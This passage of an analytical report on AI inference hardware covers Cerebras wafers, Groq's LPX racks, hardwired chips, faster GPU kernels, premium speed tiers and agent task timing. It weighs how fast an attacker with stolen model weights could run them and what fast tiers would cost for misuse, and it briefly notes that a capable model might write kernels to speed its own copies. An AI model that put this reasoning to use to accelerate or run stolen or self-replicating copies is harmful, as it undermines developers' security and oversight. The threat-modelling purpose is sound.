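Chipmakers normally cut a silicon wafer into many chips, but Cerebras leaves the wafer in one piece. Its WSE-3 chip is about 57 times the size of an Nvidia H100 and has 900,000 cores. The chip's 44 GB of memory is spread across the cores, so each core has a small share right next to it.

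Larger models need several wafers. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026), a Cerebras blog post, describes dividing the layers among the wafers, so that each token passes through one wafer after another. Only a short list of numbers has to cross from one wafer to the next. A single stream generating one token at a time occupies only one wafer at any moment, so a provider needs many streams to keep all the wafers busy. Cerebras runs GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI's Ultrafast service tier and claims speeds of up to 750 tokens per second.

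*WaferLLM* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Microsoft on an older wafer, the WSE-2, which has 40 GB of memory and reads 22,000 TB per second. The researchers wrote their own software for it and ran Llama3-8B at 2,700 tokens per second with 16-bit weights. They also report 840 tokens per second for Qwen2-72B. That model's weights take up 144 GB, so they ran only some of its layers, and the figure is presumably an extrapolation.

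Reading Llama3-8B's weights should take the wafer less than a microsecond, but generating each token took about 370 microseconds. Most of the delay comes from moving results around the wafer. A message to a distant core may pass through a thousand others, which makes it up to a thousand times slower than a core reading its own memory. The main operation in decoding, multiplying a matrix by a list of numbers, ran 606 times faster than on an A100, but the whole model ran only about 39 times faster. He and colleagues attribute the difference to Cerebras' software and hardware and to the way current models work, and they expect it to shrink.

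Bandwidth is therefore a poor guide to the speed of these chips. At Hot Chips, an industry conference, Cerebras presented a successor with 43,000 TB per second of bandwidth, about 2,000 times as much as a Rubin GPU, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The WSE-2 had about 11,000 times the bandwidth of an A100. But Cerebras claims the new system is up to 30 times as fast as GPUs and twice as fast as its predecessor.

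### 256 chips on one schedule

Groq's chips are normal-sized, so a model has to run on many of them at once. In December 2025, Nvidia licensed the technology and hired most of Groq's engineers in a deal worth about $20 billion. The result is the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 chips with a combined 128 GB of SRAM and 40 PB (40,000 TB) per second of bandwidth.

When dozens of chips share a layer, they constantly have to exchange small pieces of data. On most systems, each transfer begins with a fixed delay while the hardware chooses a link, gets the sender and receiver in step and resolves conflicts with other transfers. NVIDIA describes how the LPX avoids most of this delay:

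1. Before the model runs, a compiler, the program that turns the model into instructions for the chips, works out which chip will do each calculation and in which clock cycle it will finish.
2. The compiler then gives every message a link and a clock cycle, so that no two messages compete for the same link.
3. While the model runs, each chip sends its results in the planned cycle without checking whether the receiver is ready. The receiver uses them as soon as they arrive.
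4. The chips send results in pieces of 320 bytes, so one piece can travel while the sender calculates the next.

The schedule works only if the compiler knows exactly how long each instruction takes. Groq's designers therefore left out caches and branch prediction, two features that make ordinary processors faster on average but less predictable.

Tom's Hardware reports a chip-to-chip delay of 350 nanoseconds. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model on H100s, 160 exchanges per token, at 30 microseconds each, limited a copy to 208 tokens per second, however many chips it used. At 350 nanoseconds per exchange, the limit would be about 17,900. The real limit is lower, because an exchange among many chips can take several chip-to-chip transfers.

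Groq's previous chip had only 230 MB of memory. Patel and Singh report that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model needed about 576 of these chips in nine racks, and that each user got about 300 tokens per second, roughly ten times as many as on an H100. At 8 bits per parameter, that model fits in the memory of 140 of the new chips, a little over half a rack.

For the largest models, Nvidia proposes combining the LPX with Rubin GPUs. The GPUs can process the prompt and leave all the decoding to the LPX, or they can keep the stored context and do the calculations that need it, while the LPX handles the rest of each layer. Alternatively, the LPX can run a small draft model while the GPUs check its output. Nvidia claims such combinations are three to five times faster than Rubin GPUs alone on a model with two trillion parameters. But its published results for a model of that size are projections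 based on a hypothetical enlarged version of GPT-OSS-120B.

### What independent tests found

Artificial Analysis tested the LPX in August 2026 with Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google. The median speed was 3,431 output tokens per second with 100,000 tokens of context and 3,382 with 10,000, so the longer context did not slow the model down. NVIDIA says both companies checked that the system had not gained speed by lowering the model's precision or quality.

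The next-fastest service ran the same model at 870 tokens per second, about a quarter of the speed, but the conditions were very different. The LPX was in Nvidia's own data centres, behind a private endpoint (an address the public could not use). It handled 50 requests one after another and had no other work. As StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX enters full production* points out, its rivals were live services sharing their chips among many customers. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* normally forbids this kind of advantage, because companies that list a public service may not run its test requests on reserved hardware or in unusually small batches.

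A test with one request at a time is still useful for a bottleneck argument, because it shows how fast one copy can run with a whole rack to itself. It does not measure the rack's total throughput. *Nvidia begins production of Groq AI racks after $20B purchase* (Avcıoğlu, 2026) describes 3,400 tokens per second as what a rack can generate, but a rack serving several requests at once might generate more in total.

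Nvidia has also reported higher speeds from its own tests. In a demonstration at Hot Chips, Gemma 4 31B ran at 10,996 tokens per second, a figure Nvidia's speaker called "self-reported". On SPEED-Bench, an open set of coding problems, Nvidia measured a median of 4,767 tokens per second. Some of the variation between tests may come from the type of text, because speculative decoding speeds up some kinds of output more than others. Artificial Analysis uses varied prompts for this reason.

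The speed multiple depends even more on the baseline. Compared with the rival service at 870 tokens per second, k is about 3.9. But Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs Gemma 4 31B* lists the same model at 35 tokens per second, which would make k about 98. With unlimited copies, the 90-day software project takes 8.0 days at the lower multiple and 4.6 days at the higher one. Gemma 4 31B may not be able to do such a project at any speed, since it scores 19 on Artificial Analysis' intelligence index, compared with 44 for Grok 4.6. The test did not cover models with a trillion parameters, for which the LPX's small memory is a much bigger problem.

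Later measurements from Artificial Analysis won't be directly comparable, because since 3 November 2026 the firm has included the wait for the first token when it calculates output speed. Suppose a system takes three seconds to process a long prompt and then writes 5,000 tokens at 3,431 per second. Under the new definition, its speed is about 1,120 tokens per second, although it generates text at the same rate.

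### Models fixed in the circuitry

Taalas, a Canadian start-up, went further and built a model's weights into the circuits of a chip. Its HC1 runs only Llama 3.1 8B, and Taalas claims more than 17,000 tokens per second for each user. Taalas measured this speed itself, so the figure is weaker evidence than the LPX test. The measurement used about 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, so it does not cover long contexts.

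The chip needs no HBM, but its owner cannot load a different model. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026) reports that users can still change the context length and fine-tune the model with LoRA, a method that adds a small set of adjustable weights to the fixed ones. Any other change to the model requires a new chip, which takes about two months to make. Llama 3.1 was a year and a half old when Taalas announced the HC1 in February 2026.

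The HC1 is about the size of an H100 and holds 8 billion parameters, so a trillion-parameter model would need about 125 chips at the same density. kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* gives a simulated speed of about 12,000 tokens per second for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, has since bought Taalas for up to $2.9 billion. *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026) reports that AMD wants to use the technology alongside its GPUs but hasn't said when products will appear. Someone who stole a model's weights would struggle to use this kind of chip because they would need a chip factory's cooperation.

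### Faster software for ordinary GPUs

GPUs have become faster at inference partly because programmers have written better kernels. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. GPUs also have a little SRAM, and a good kernel uses it to access HBM less often.

FlashAttention is the best-known example. In attention, the part of a layer that relates tokens to one another, a simple kernel writes a large table of intermediate results to HBM and then reads it back. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks small enough to fit in SRAM and never writes out all of it. Patel and Singh report that the first version reached 25 to 40% of a GPU's peak arithmetic speed and that the second reached 50 to 73% on an A100. On the newer H100, the second version reached only about 35%, and programmers wrote a third to use the chip's new features.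 These gains matter most for processing long prompts.

Processing a prompt (prefill) and generating the response (decoding) slow each other down when they share a chip, so many providers now run prefill on one group of GPUs and send the stored context to another group for decoding. The new racks also separate the two phases, but use a different type of chip for each. For example, Cerebras agreed in July 2026 to combine its wafers with AMD GPUs that process the prompts.

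AI models now help to write the kernels. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026), a post on Nvidia's blog, reports that the model generates tokens up to eight times faster in its Ultrafast tier than in its Standard tier, on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. In the post, OpenAI's chief technology officer for compute says the company used its internal models to optimise inference on these chips, and OpenAI's head of inference says Astra can write high-performance kernels. Both companies benefit from this account, and the post doesn't separate the effect of better kernels from other changes, such as smaller batches. The eightfold figure is therefore weak evidence of how much AI-written software contributes.

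If the claims are broadly right, however, a developer can't work out an attacker's speed from the attacker's hardware. New kernels can make GPUs faster years after they were bought, and anyone with a copy of the software can use it on the same type of chip. A capable model might write kernels that speed up its own copies.

### Who can get fast hardware

Fast chips can already run some open-weight models cheaply. Artificial Analysis' *Groq*, a page on Groq's public cloud service, lists gpt-oss-20b at 891 tokens per second and $0.10 per million tokens, and Llama 3.1 8B at 645 tokens per second and $0.05 per million. Cerebras was already offering Llama 3.1 8B at 1,800 tokens per second in August 2024, and Willison (2024), in *28th August 2024*, got 1,833 from its demonstration page. These are small models, and the companies that run them can see what their customers ask for.

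The newest hardware is harder to get. NVIDIA (2026) announced full production of the LPX in August and named Nebius, a cloud company, as the first to adopt it. Avcıoğlu reports that Nebius expected its racks to be working later in the year. Groq plans to offer the LPX through its own cloud, and Amazon's cloud division says it will also deploy the chips. Cerebras has promised much of its output to OpenAI, which agreed in January 2026 to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity through 2028 for more than $10 billion. Even so, when OpenAI introduced the Ultrafast tier on Cerebras hardware in August, only selected customers could use it. Er says access will grow as capacity does.

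Supply could increase quickly because SRAM designs don't need HBM. Patel and Singh cite a forecast that the HBM shortage will last at least until the end of 2027. Tom's Hardware reported in March that Samsung, which makes the Groq chips, had raised production from about 9,000 wafers to 15,000.

An attacker who had stolen a trillion-parameter model would have trouble using such chips. They would need about eight LPX racks or 23 Cerebras wafers, and few organisations own that many. Renting them would mean loading the stolen weights onto somebody else's machines. The chips are also hard to program. He et al. wrote about 9,000 lines of code to run a few open-weight models on a single wafer. The same stolen model could fit on four Rubin GPUs or 13 H100s, and widely available software already runs on GPUs. A developer estimating how fast a stolen model could run should therefore probably assume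 well-optimised GPUs. For misuse of a public service, the relevant speed is that of the fastest tier the attacker can buy.

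## How quickly the speed of a single copy has grown

A bottleneck argument has to assume some speed for each copy, so a developer needs to know how soon that assumption will be out of date. Three measures of speed give different answers:

- The standard speed is what customers get by default from one of the strongest models of the day. It has hardly risen since 2023.
- The premium speed is the fastest at which anybody sells one of those models. It jumped in August 2026.
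- The same-ability speed is the fastest at which anybody runs a model of some fixed level of ability. It has risen a lot, but in a few large steps.

The table lists speeds for large models. The only 2023 figure comes from Chen and colleagues' laboratory test of Chinchilla. Most figures from July 2024 to February 2026 come from Willison's *16 posts tagged “llm-performance”* (2026), a set of running notes on fast models. The standard speeds for May 2026 are spot checks from Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). Most later figures come from companies' own announcements, such as OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), Xiaomi MiMo's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026) and an Amazon launch covered in Computertrends' *Amazon představil Trainium3SR*. "About" marks a speed calculated from a ratio. For example, OpenAI gives one model's speed as 750 tokens per second and as 14 times Standard,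 so its Standard speed should be about 54 tokens per second.

| Date | Model and tier | Hardware | Tokens per second | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Chinchilla, laboratory test | 16 AI chips | 71 | DeepMind |
| July 2024 | Llama 3 70B, tuned by Groq | Groq | 330 | Willison |
| August 2024 | Llama 3.1 70B | Cerebras | 450 | Cerebras |
| October 2024 | Llama 3.1 70B | Cerebras | 2,000 | Willison |
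| February 2025 | Mistral Large 2 | Cerebras | over 1,100 | Cerebras |
| August 2025 | Kimi K2, standard | not stated | 10 | Moonshot |
| August 2025 | Kimi K2, turbo | not stated | 40 | Moonshot |
| August 2025 | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Cerebras | 2,000 | Cerebras |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | not stated | about 73 | Windsurf |
| October 2025 | SWE-1.5 | Cerebras | up to 950 | Windsurf |
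| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | Cerebras | over 1,000, then 1,200 | OpenAI |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5, standard | not stated | 30–35 | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, standard | not stated | 40–45 | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard | not stated | 50–60 | Epoch AI |
| June 2026 | MiMo-V2.5-Pro, UltraSpeed | ordinary GPUs | over 1,000 | Xiaomi |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5, standard | not stated | about 68 | Artificial Analysis |
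| August 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, fast mode | not stated | about 150 | Artificial Analysis |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Standard | not stated | about 54 | OpenAI |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | Cerebras | up to 750 | OpenAI |
| August 2026 | Gemma 4 31B, private test | Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | Artificial Analysis |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | Nvidia Blackwell | up to 8 times Standard | Nvidia |
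| December 2026 | Ergo | Amazon Trainium3SR | up to 2,200 | Amazon |

The two Claude figures for August come from Er, who used Artificial Analysis' measurements to claim that Sol Ultrafast was 11 times faster than Fable 5 and 5 times faster than Opus 4.8's fast mode.

### Standard speeds

By default, the strongest models of 2026 ran at roughly 30 to 70 tokens per second, no faster than Chinchilla in 2023. Chinchilla was running in a laboratory, though, and the best commercial models of 2023 may have been slower. Even if they ran at 20 tokens per second, reaching 54 by August 2026 would mean growth of only about a third per year.

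Growth that slow would be hard to see in the data. Epoch AI puts Opus 4.7 at 40 to 45 tokens per second, while the website Build Fast with AI puts it at roughly 61. Epoch AI warns that these speeds vary a lot over time. Sol's 54 is uncertain too. Diario TI's *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol* (2026) points out that OpenAI's two figures are both maximums and that the announcement doesn't specify how many requests reach them.

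OpenAI's speed guarantees don't show a rising trend either. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists a guarantee of over 80 tokens per second for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, over 50 for the full-size models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, and over 80 for GPT-5.6 Sol. So newer flagship models aren't consistently faster than older ones, even when the customer pays extra for Fast mode. These are all current guarantees, so they don't show how fast GPT-4o was when it came out.

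Chips have improved a lot over the same period, but a provider can use better chips to serve more customers or run a larger model instead of making each copy faster. Epoch AI treats 35 tokens per second as roughly the slowest speed users find acceptable. In its model of a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, total output keeps rising until the rack handles about 870 requests at once, so the provider has a reason to add requests up to that point.

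Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, is an exception. Its standard speed rose from 10 tokens per second for Kimi K2 in August 2025 to about 35 for Kimi K2.6 in May 2026, but this only brought it up to the speed of its competitors. A developer who assumed in 2023 that a copy would run at 50 tokens per second would still have been about right in 2026 for the default service.

### What the faster tiers cost

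Providers now sell the same model at several speeds. Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It ran 2.5 times faster and cost six times as much, at $150 instead of $25 per million output tokens for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. Fast mode became cheaper over the year. *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode* quotes Anthropic's price of $50, twice the standard rate, and Anthropic's *Fast mode* lists $40 for Opus 5.5. The stronger Fable 5.2 costs $80 in fast mode. The advertised speedup over standard mode is still at most 2.5 times for all of these models.

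Anthropic says fast mode runs the same model in a different configuration, with no change in its abilities. If so, tests of what the standard version can do also apply to the fast one.

OpenAI has two faster tiers. Fast mode, which it called Priority processing until July 2026, runs Sol up to 2.5 times faster than Standard and costs $40 per million output tokens. Ultrafast runs Sol up to 14 times faster. OpenAI offered it to selected customers in August without announcing a price. Harris reports that by October OpenAI had made GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast available to developers through its API and to eligible ChatGPT Work and Codex users. GPT-6.1 Sol Ultrafast, also from October, costs six times the Standard price per token.

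Harris gives no token rate for Astra Ultrafast. If Astra's Standard speed is between 30 and 70 tokens per second, like those of other strong models, Ultrafast would run eight times faster, at between 240 and 560. Astra's fastest tier would then be slower than Sol was in August, so the premium speed can fall when a stronger model comes out.

More speed doesn't always cost proportionally more:

| Tier | Speed compared with standard | Price compared with standard |
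|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 turbo (August 2025) | 4 times | 2 times at launch, then 4 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 fast mode (February 2026) | 2.5 times | 6 times |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro UltraSpeed (June 2026) | about 10 times | 3 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 fast mode (2026) | 2.5 times | 2 times |

Xiaomi's price was promotional. UltraSpeed was available for only two weeks, and customers had to apply because Xiaomi had little hardware to spare for it. Its speed matters more for safety than its price does. Xiaomi says MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which has a trillion parameters, ran at over 1,000 tokens per second on ordinary GPUs, using software developed with a partner called TileRT. If that is right, somebody who stole a model of that size might not need Cerebras or Groq chips to run it this fast, although they would need equally good software.

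These prices are unlikely to stop a serious attacker. The software project from earlier has 13.5 days of sequential thinking, or about 58 million tokens at 50 tokens per second. Those tokens would cost about $8,700 at the original fast-mode price for Opus 4.6 and $2,300 at the current price for Opus 5.5. Input tokens would add to this, perhaps by a lot, but the attacker only needs to pay for speed during the sequential part and can do the divisible work at the standard rate.

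Providers also limit use of the faster tiers. Anthropic sets a separate rate limit for fast mode, and OpenAI may move traffic to Standard processing when a customer's use of Fast mode rises too quickly. These rules make it hard to run thousands of fast copies, but one long chain of reasoning needs only one copy.

A provider can also withdraw a faster tier. Anthropic removed fast mode for Opus 4.7 in July 2026 and scheduled it to be removed for Opus 4.8 at the end of November. Requests for fast mode on Opus 4.6 now mostly run at standard speed. An older closed model's top speed can therefore fall, while anyone with a copy of an open model can keep running it on faster hardware.

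### Steps instead of a trend

The easiest way to measure speed at a fixed level of ability is to follow one model. In July 2024, Groq ran its version of Llama 3 70B at 330 tokens per second. Cerebras ran the similar Llama 3.1 70B at 450 in August and at 2,000 by the end of October, a sixfold increase over Groq's speed in three and a half months. Willison's notes, which run to June 2026, contain no faster figure for the model. At the earlier rate of growth, it would have reached about a million tokens per second by the end of October 2025.

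The speed of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B rose from 1,800 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware in August 2024 to 17,000 on Taalas' chip in February 2026. That is growth of about 4.5 times per year, but it is based on only two points and reflects a switch to a chip that can run no other model. Taalas also compressed the model to a mixture of 3 and 6 bits per parameter, so the two versions may not be equally capable. Tracking a single model also understates how quickly speed grows at a fixed level of ability, because developers keep building smaller models that match older, larger ones.

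The fastest speeds on Cerebras hardware have not risen since October 2024, when Llama 3.1 70B ran at 2,000 tokens per second. Later models ran at 750 to 2,000 tokens per second, and the most recent, Sol, was the slowest. But the models became much more capable. GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark was a step towards the strongest models, though Neowin's *OpenAI introduces GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark, an ultra-fast coding model powered by Cerebras* describes it as a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex that performs worse than the full model. Sol was OpenAI's most intelligent model when it moved to Cerebras in August 2026, 22 months after Llama 3.1 70B reached 2,000 tokens per second.

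The jump in premium speed therefore came mostly from running a stronger model on a kind of hardware that was already fast. This is only one case, but it suggests that a developer can get some warning of such jumps. If somebody already runs a large open model at 1,000 or 2,000 tokens per second, the strongest models could reach a similar speed as soon as a provider decides to pay for the hardware.

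Software improvements produce smaller increases in speed. Nine days after OpenAI launched Codex-Spark at about 1,000 tokens per second, the company said it had made the model about 30% faster.

The newest advance is Amazon's Trainium3SR, announced on 1 December 2026. It reads the prompt on Amazon's existing Trainium3 chip and generates the answer on a new chip with SRAM. Ergo, a coding model that Amazon introduced the same day, runs at over 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and at up to 2,200 on the combined system. Computertrends reports that models of similar ability usually run at less than half of Ergo's speed on Trainium3 alone. These figures all come from Amazon, and the system is in limited preview. Amazon also plans to optimise other companies' models for it, which could bring another jump in premium speed.

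Amazon's next ordinary chip, Trainium4, should have five times the memory bandwidth of Trainium3, according to Gigazine's *爆速でAIモデルを動かす専用システム「Trainium3SR」をAmazonが発表* (2026). Under Epoch AI's rule that speed varies with the cube root of bandwidth, a copy would run about 1.7 times as fast, much less than the fivefold gain Amazon claims from adding the SRAM chip.

A growth rate for premium speeds would not mean much, because it would depend heavily on the end date. From February to July 2026, Anthropic's fast mode stayed at 2.5 times the standard speed. With one more month included, the growth would be fivefold, from about 150 tokens per second for Opus 4.8 to 750 for Sol.

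### Growth in the number of copies

The number of copies that the world's chips can run has grown more steadily. Epoch AI estimates that global inference capacity for a model of fixed size grows by a factor of 3.4 per year. Total computing power grows at the same rate and sets the limit in the long run, because total memory bandwidth grows faster, by a factor of 4.1 per year.

Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that if they all ran a model like Kimi K2.6, they could generate 20 billion output tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts, or 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. At 35 tokens per second per copy, that is enough for about 570 million copies with the short prompts or 14 million with the long ones, and even 14 million is far more than most projects could use.

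Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a lower growth rate of 2.5 times per year, but this is for the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, while the 3.4 figure is for all the chips in use. Sales grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown more slowly since. If they continue to grow 2.5 times per year, growth in the total computing power in use will eventually slow to the same rate.

An attacker with a fixed budget can't buy more chips just because the world has more of them, so neither rate applies. The relevant trend is how much computing power a dollar buys, which according to Epoch AI has grown by 49% per year since 2023. At that rate, the same money buys about 3.3 times as much after three years, while global capacity grows about 39 times.

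Even the larger increase does little for a project with a sequential bottleneck. The software project takes 18.7 days with 100 copies at the original speed. Multiplying the copies by 39, to match three years of growth in the world's chips, reduces that to 18.0 days, a saving of 17 hours. Keeping 100 copies and making them 14 times faster, as OpenAI says its new Ultrafast service tier does for Sol, reduces it to 5.5 days.

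Speed may remain hard to buy even as the supply of chips grows. Epoch AI estimates from rough indicators that demand for tokens grows about tenfold per year, much faster than capacity, and it expects the price of using large models to rise as a result. Fast copies use more computing capacity per token, so a shortage would give providers a reason to ration them. So far, though, the price of Anthropic's fast mode has fallen.

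### The AI 2027 forecast

The scenario AI 2027 came with a forecast of serial speed. In April 2025, Dean predicted how a leading AI company would run the models that automate its research:

| Quarter of 2027 | Copies | Tokens per second for each copy | Model size, trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300,000 | 230 | 10 |
| Second | 400,000 | 290 | 10 |
| Third | 500,000 | 360 | 5 |
| Fourth | 600,000 | 430 | 2 |

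Sol Ultrafast's 750 tokens per second is the maximum speed of a tier that OpenAI opened to a small group of customers. Dean's forecast for the end of 2027 is an average over hundreds of thousands of copies inside one company, so the 750 figure doesn't show that progress is more than a year ahead of the forecast. Dean also expected that a company could choose anything from a few copies at 1,350 tokens per second to far more copies at 45. His forecast assumes that the company will value speed and the number of copies about equally and choose something in between.

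A few fast copies barely raise the average speed. If a company runs 99% of its copies at 54 tokens per second and 1% at 750, the average is 61. A quarter of the copies would have to run at 750 to bring the average to 230, and more than half to bring it to 430. If AI companies run their research models at about the speed of their standard services, the average will have to more than quadruple to match the forecast for early 2027.

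AI companies may not run their internal copies at that speed, however. OpenAI says that a group of its developers and researchers uses Sol in Ultrafast mode, but AI companies generally don't publish how fast their internal copies run, so public speeds can't show whether the forecast is on track.

The unit is also ambiguous, because one of Dean's tables gives the speeds in forward passes per second and another gives the same numbers in tokens per second. If the unit is passes, then with speculative decoding at 2.8 tokens per pass, 230 passes per second would be about 640 tokens per second, which is much closer to Ultrafast's speed.

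Hardware has improved faster than Dean expected in some respects. He predicted a wafer-sized chip with 34,000 TB per second of memory bandwidth for 2027 or 2028, and in 2026 Cerebras presented one with 43,000. Nvidia's Rubin reads memory at 22 TB per second, compared with the 19.2 he predicted for an Nvidia chip in 2027, although it has less than half the memory he expected. But his forecast also depends on an inference chip that the AI company designs itself, which would read memory about 33 times as fast as Rubin.

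The predicted increase from 230 to 430 tokens per second during 2027 doesn't require faster chips. Dean expects algorithms to improve so much that a model with 2 trillion parameters outperforms the earlier one with 10 trillion. Epoch AI's rule is that speed varies with the inverse square root of the number of parameters, so a model one fifth the size runs about 2.2 times faster, which is more than the predicted increase. Providers of standard services have not used such gains to make their services faster, and a company automating its own research could also use them to run more copies or a larger model instead.

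## How much of a speed gain reaches the whole task

A model copy that generates tokens 14 times faster rarely finishes a job in one-fourteenth of the time. Models usually do long jobs as agents, working in a loop where they write some text, use a tool such as a search engine or a programming environment, read the result and write again. Faster generation reduces the time spent writing but not the time the tool takes.

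### Where an agent's time goes

*Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) breaks an agent's time down in roughly this way:

time = wait for the first token + output tokens / serial speed + time spent in tools

The wait for the first token includes any queue for the chips and the time the model takes to read new input. An agent goes through this wait each time it calls the model. The time spent in tools is each tool's delay multiplied by the number of times the agent uses it. Serial speed affects only the middle term, the time spent generating tokens. The formula leaves out any time the agent may spend waiting for people.

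The best record of real use is *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026). It analysed about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers worked with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. The sessions included about 430,000 tool uses, and an average request took 4.3 minutes. Generation took 41% of the total time and tools took about 60% (the shares add up to slightly more than 100%). Even if generation had taken no time, the agents would have finished only about 1.7 times as fast.

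Between requests, the agents waited for the developers. Over whole sessions, people accounted for 92.3% of the time, tools for 4.8% and generation for 3.3%. Some developers left sessions open for days, which inflates the human share. When the researchers capped each gap at an hour, that share fell to 64.3% and generation rose to 14.5%.

Most requests were quite different from the average, with median times of 28.8 seconds for generation and 0.3 seconds for tools. But the 4% of tool uses that lasted more than a minute made up 85% of all tool time. Faster generation would therefore shorten most requests a lot but reduce the total time much less, and the total is what matters for a long project with a deadline.

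Not all tool time counts as outside waiting (c). One of Claude Code's tools starts another agent, which spends much of its time generating text. Another tool asks the user a question. Some tools could also run at the same time. So 60% is too high an estimate of c.

The 41% for generation overstates what faster decoding can save, because that figure includes the wait for the first token. Zhu and colleagues estimate that Codex waited 3.1 seconds for the first token at each step and then generated about 61 tokens per second. Its median step produced 184 tokens, which takes 3.0 seconds at that speed. If decoding became 14 times faster and nothing else changed, the step would take 3.3 seconds instead of 6.1, which is less than twice as fast.

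### Differences between kinds of work

Tools take the largest share of an agent's running time when they do heavy computation. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, ran ten agent applications and found that in five, tools and other components took about as much time as the language model or more. An agent that did machine learning research spent 90% of its time running experiments. One that operated a desktop computer through its screen spent over 70% of its time on work done by the desktop. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025) reports that tools running on ordinary processors took up to 88% of the time in its tests.

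In *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026), searching a local collection of documents took 62% of the time on question-answering tasks, while running commands took 39% on coding tasks.

The model takes most of the time when tools only look things up. *SPORK* (2026) reports that tools took 16% of the time on a benchmark with simulated business databases and 37% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. The median wait on BrowseComp was 1.19 seconds, but one wait in twenty lasted 70 seconds or more. *DynAMO* (2026) reports that tools took about 9% of the time in a system for managing industrial equipment. The paper first reported a tool time of zero because the tools had not been timed. The 9% comes from artificial delays of 0.8 to 2.5 seconds, added after reviewers objected, so it depends on how realistic those delays are.

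The table applies the extended formula to one copy. It counts all time outside tools as generation, so the speedups are upper estimates.

| Work | Source | Model's share of the time | Speedup at k = 14 | Limit with unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managing industrial equipment | DynAMO | 91% | 6.4 | 11 |
| Looking things up in business databases | SPORK | 84% | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| Finding obscure facts on the web | SPORK | 63% | 2.4 | 2.7 |
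| Coding benchmarks | Not All AI Agents Are Equal | 61% | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Developers' coding requests | Zhu and colleagues | 41% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Answering questions from local documents | Not All AI Agents Are Equal | 38% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Operating a desktop | Chang and colleagues | under 30% | under 1.4 | under 1.4 |
| Machine learning research | Chang and colleagues | 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |

These shares depend on the equipment and the surrounding software as well as the work. Chang and colleagues point out that the same application can seem to spend most of its time on the model if the model is slow, or on tools if the tools are slow. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) reports that tools took between 13% and 48% of the time, depending on the tasks and on the program that ran the agent. That program's own work took up to another 9%.

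Short tests can also overstate the share of time spent on start-up, which a long project does only once. *AgentCgroup* (2026) timed 144 coding tasks that mostly took 5 to 11 minutes. The model's reasoning took 40 to 45% of the time, and starting up the agent and its working environment took 31 to 48%. Without the start-up time, the model's share was about 80% with Claude Haiku and 65% with GLM. In a project lasting weeks, the model's share would be closer to these higher figures if the project's tools were similar.

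### What Cerebras' test implies

Cerebras has published one comparison of the same model at two speeds on whole tasks. Er reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional knowledge work, 5.6 times faster in the Ultrafast tier, with no loss of quality. OpenAI says this tier generates tokens up to 14 times faster than Standard.

If both figures are right and the comparison was with Standard, they show how much of the original time went to generation. Call that share g. At 14 times the speed, generation takes g/14 and everything else still takes 1 − g, so

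1/5.6 = g/14 + (1 − g)

This gives g = 0.88. The other 12% of the original time would limit the speedup to about 8.7, however fast the model became. In the Ultrafast tier, that part already takes about two thirds of the task's time. Doubling the token speed again would raise the speedup only from 5.6 to 6.8.

Er doesn't name the baseline's tier, however. The test ran in Codex at medium reasoning effort on 31 July 2026, and the slower model is described only as "GPT 5.6 Sol". The other likely baseline is OpenAI's Fast mode, which is up to 2.5 times faster than Standard. Ultrafast would be 14/2.5 = 5.6 times faster than Fast mode, exactly the speedup that Cerebras reports. The whole task would then have sped up as much as token generation did, implying that opening files and running programs took no time. That is hard to believe for work in Codex, so Standard is the more likely baseline, but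 the exact match is a good reason to ask Cerebras which tier it used.

The result also depends on how close Ultrafast's average speed was to the "up to" figure. If Ultrafast averaged only 10 times the Standard speed during the test, generation took 91% of the original time and the limit is about 11. At 8 times, generation's share is 94% and the limit is about 16. The calculation would also count any time saved by a shorter wait for the first token on Cerebras' system as faster generation. The limit of 8.7 is therefore a rough estimate for one kind of work, based on figures from two companies that sell the service.

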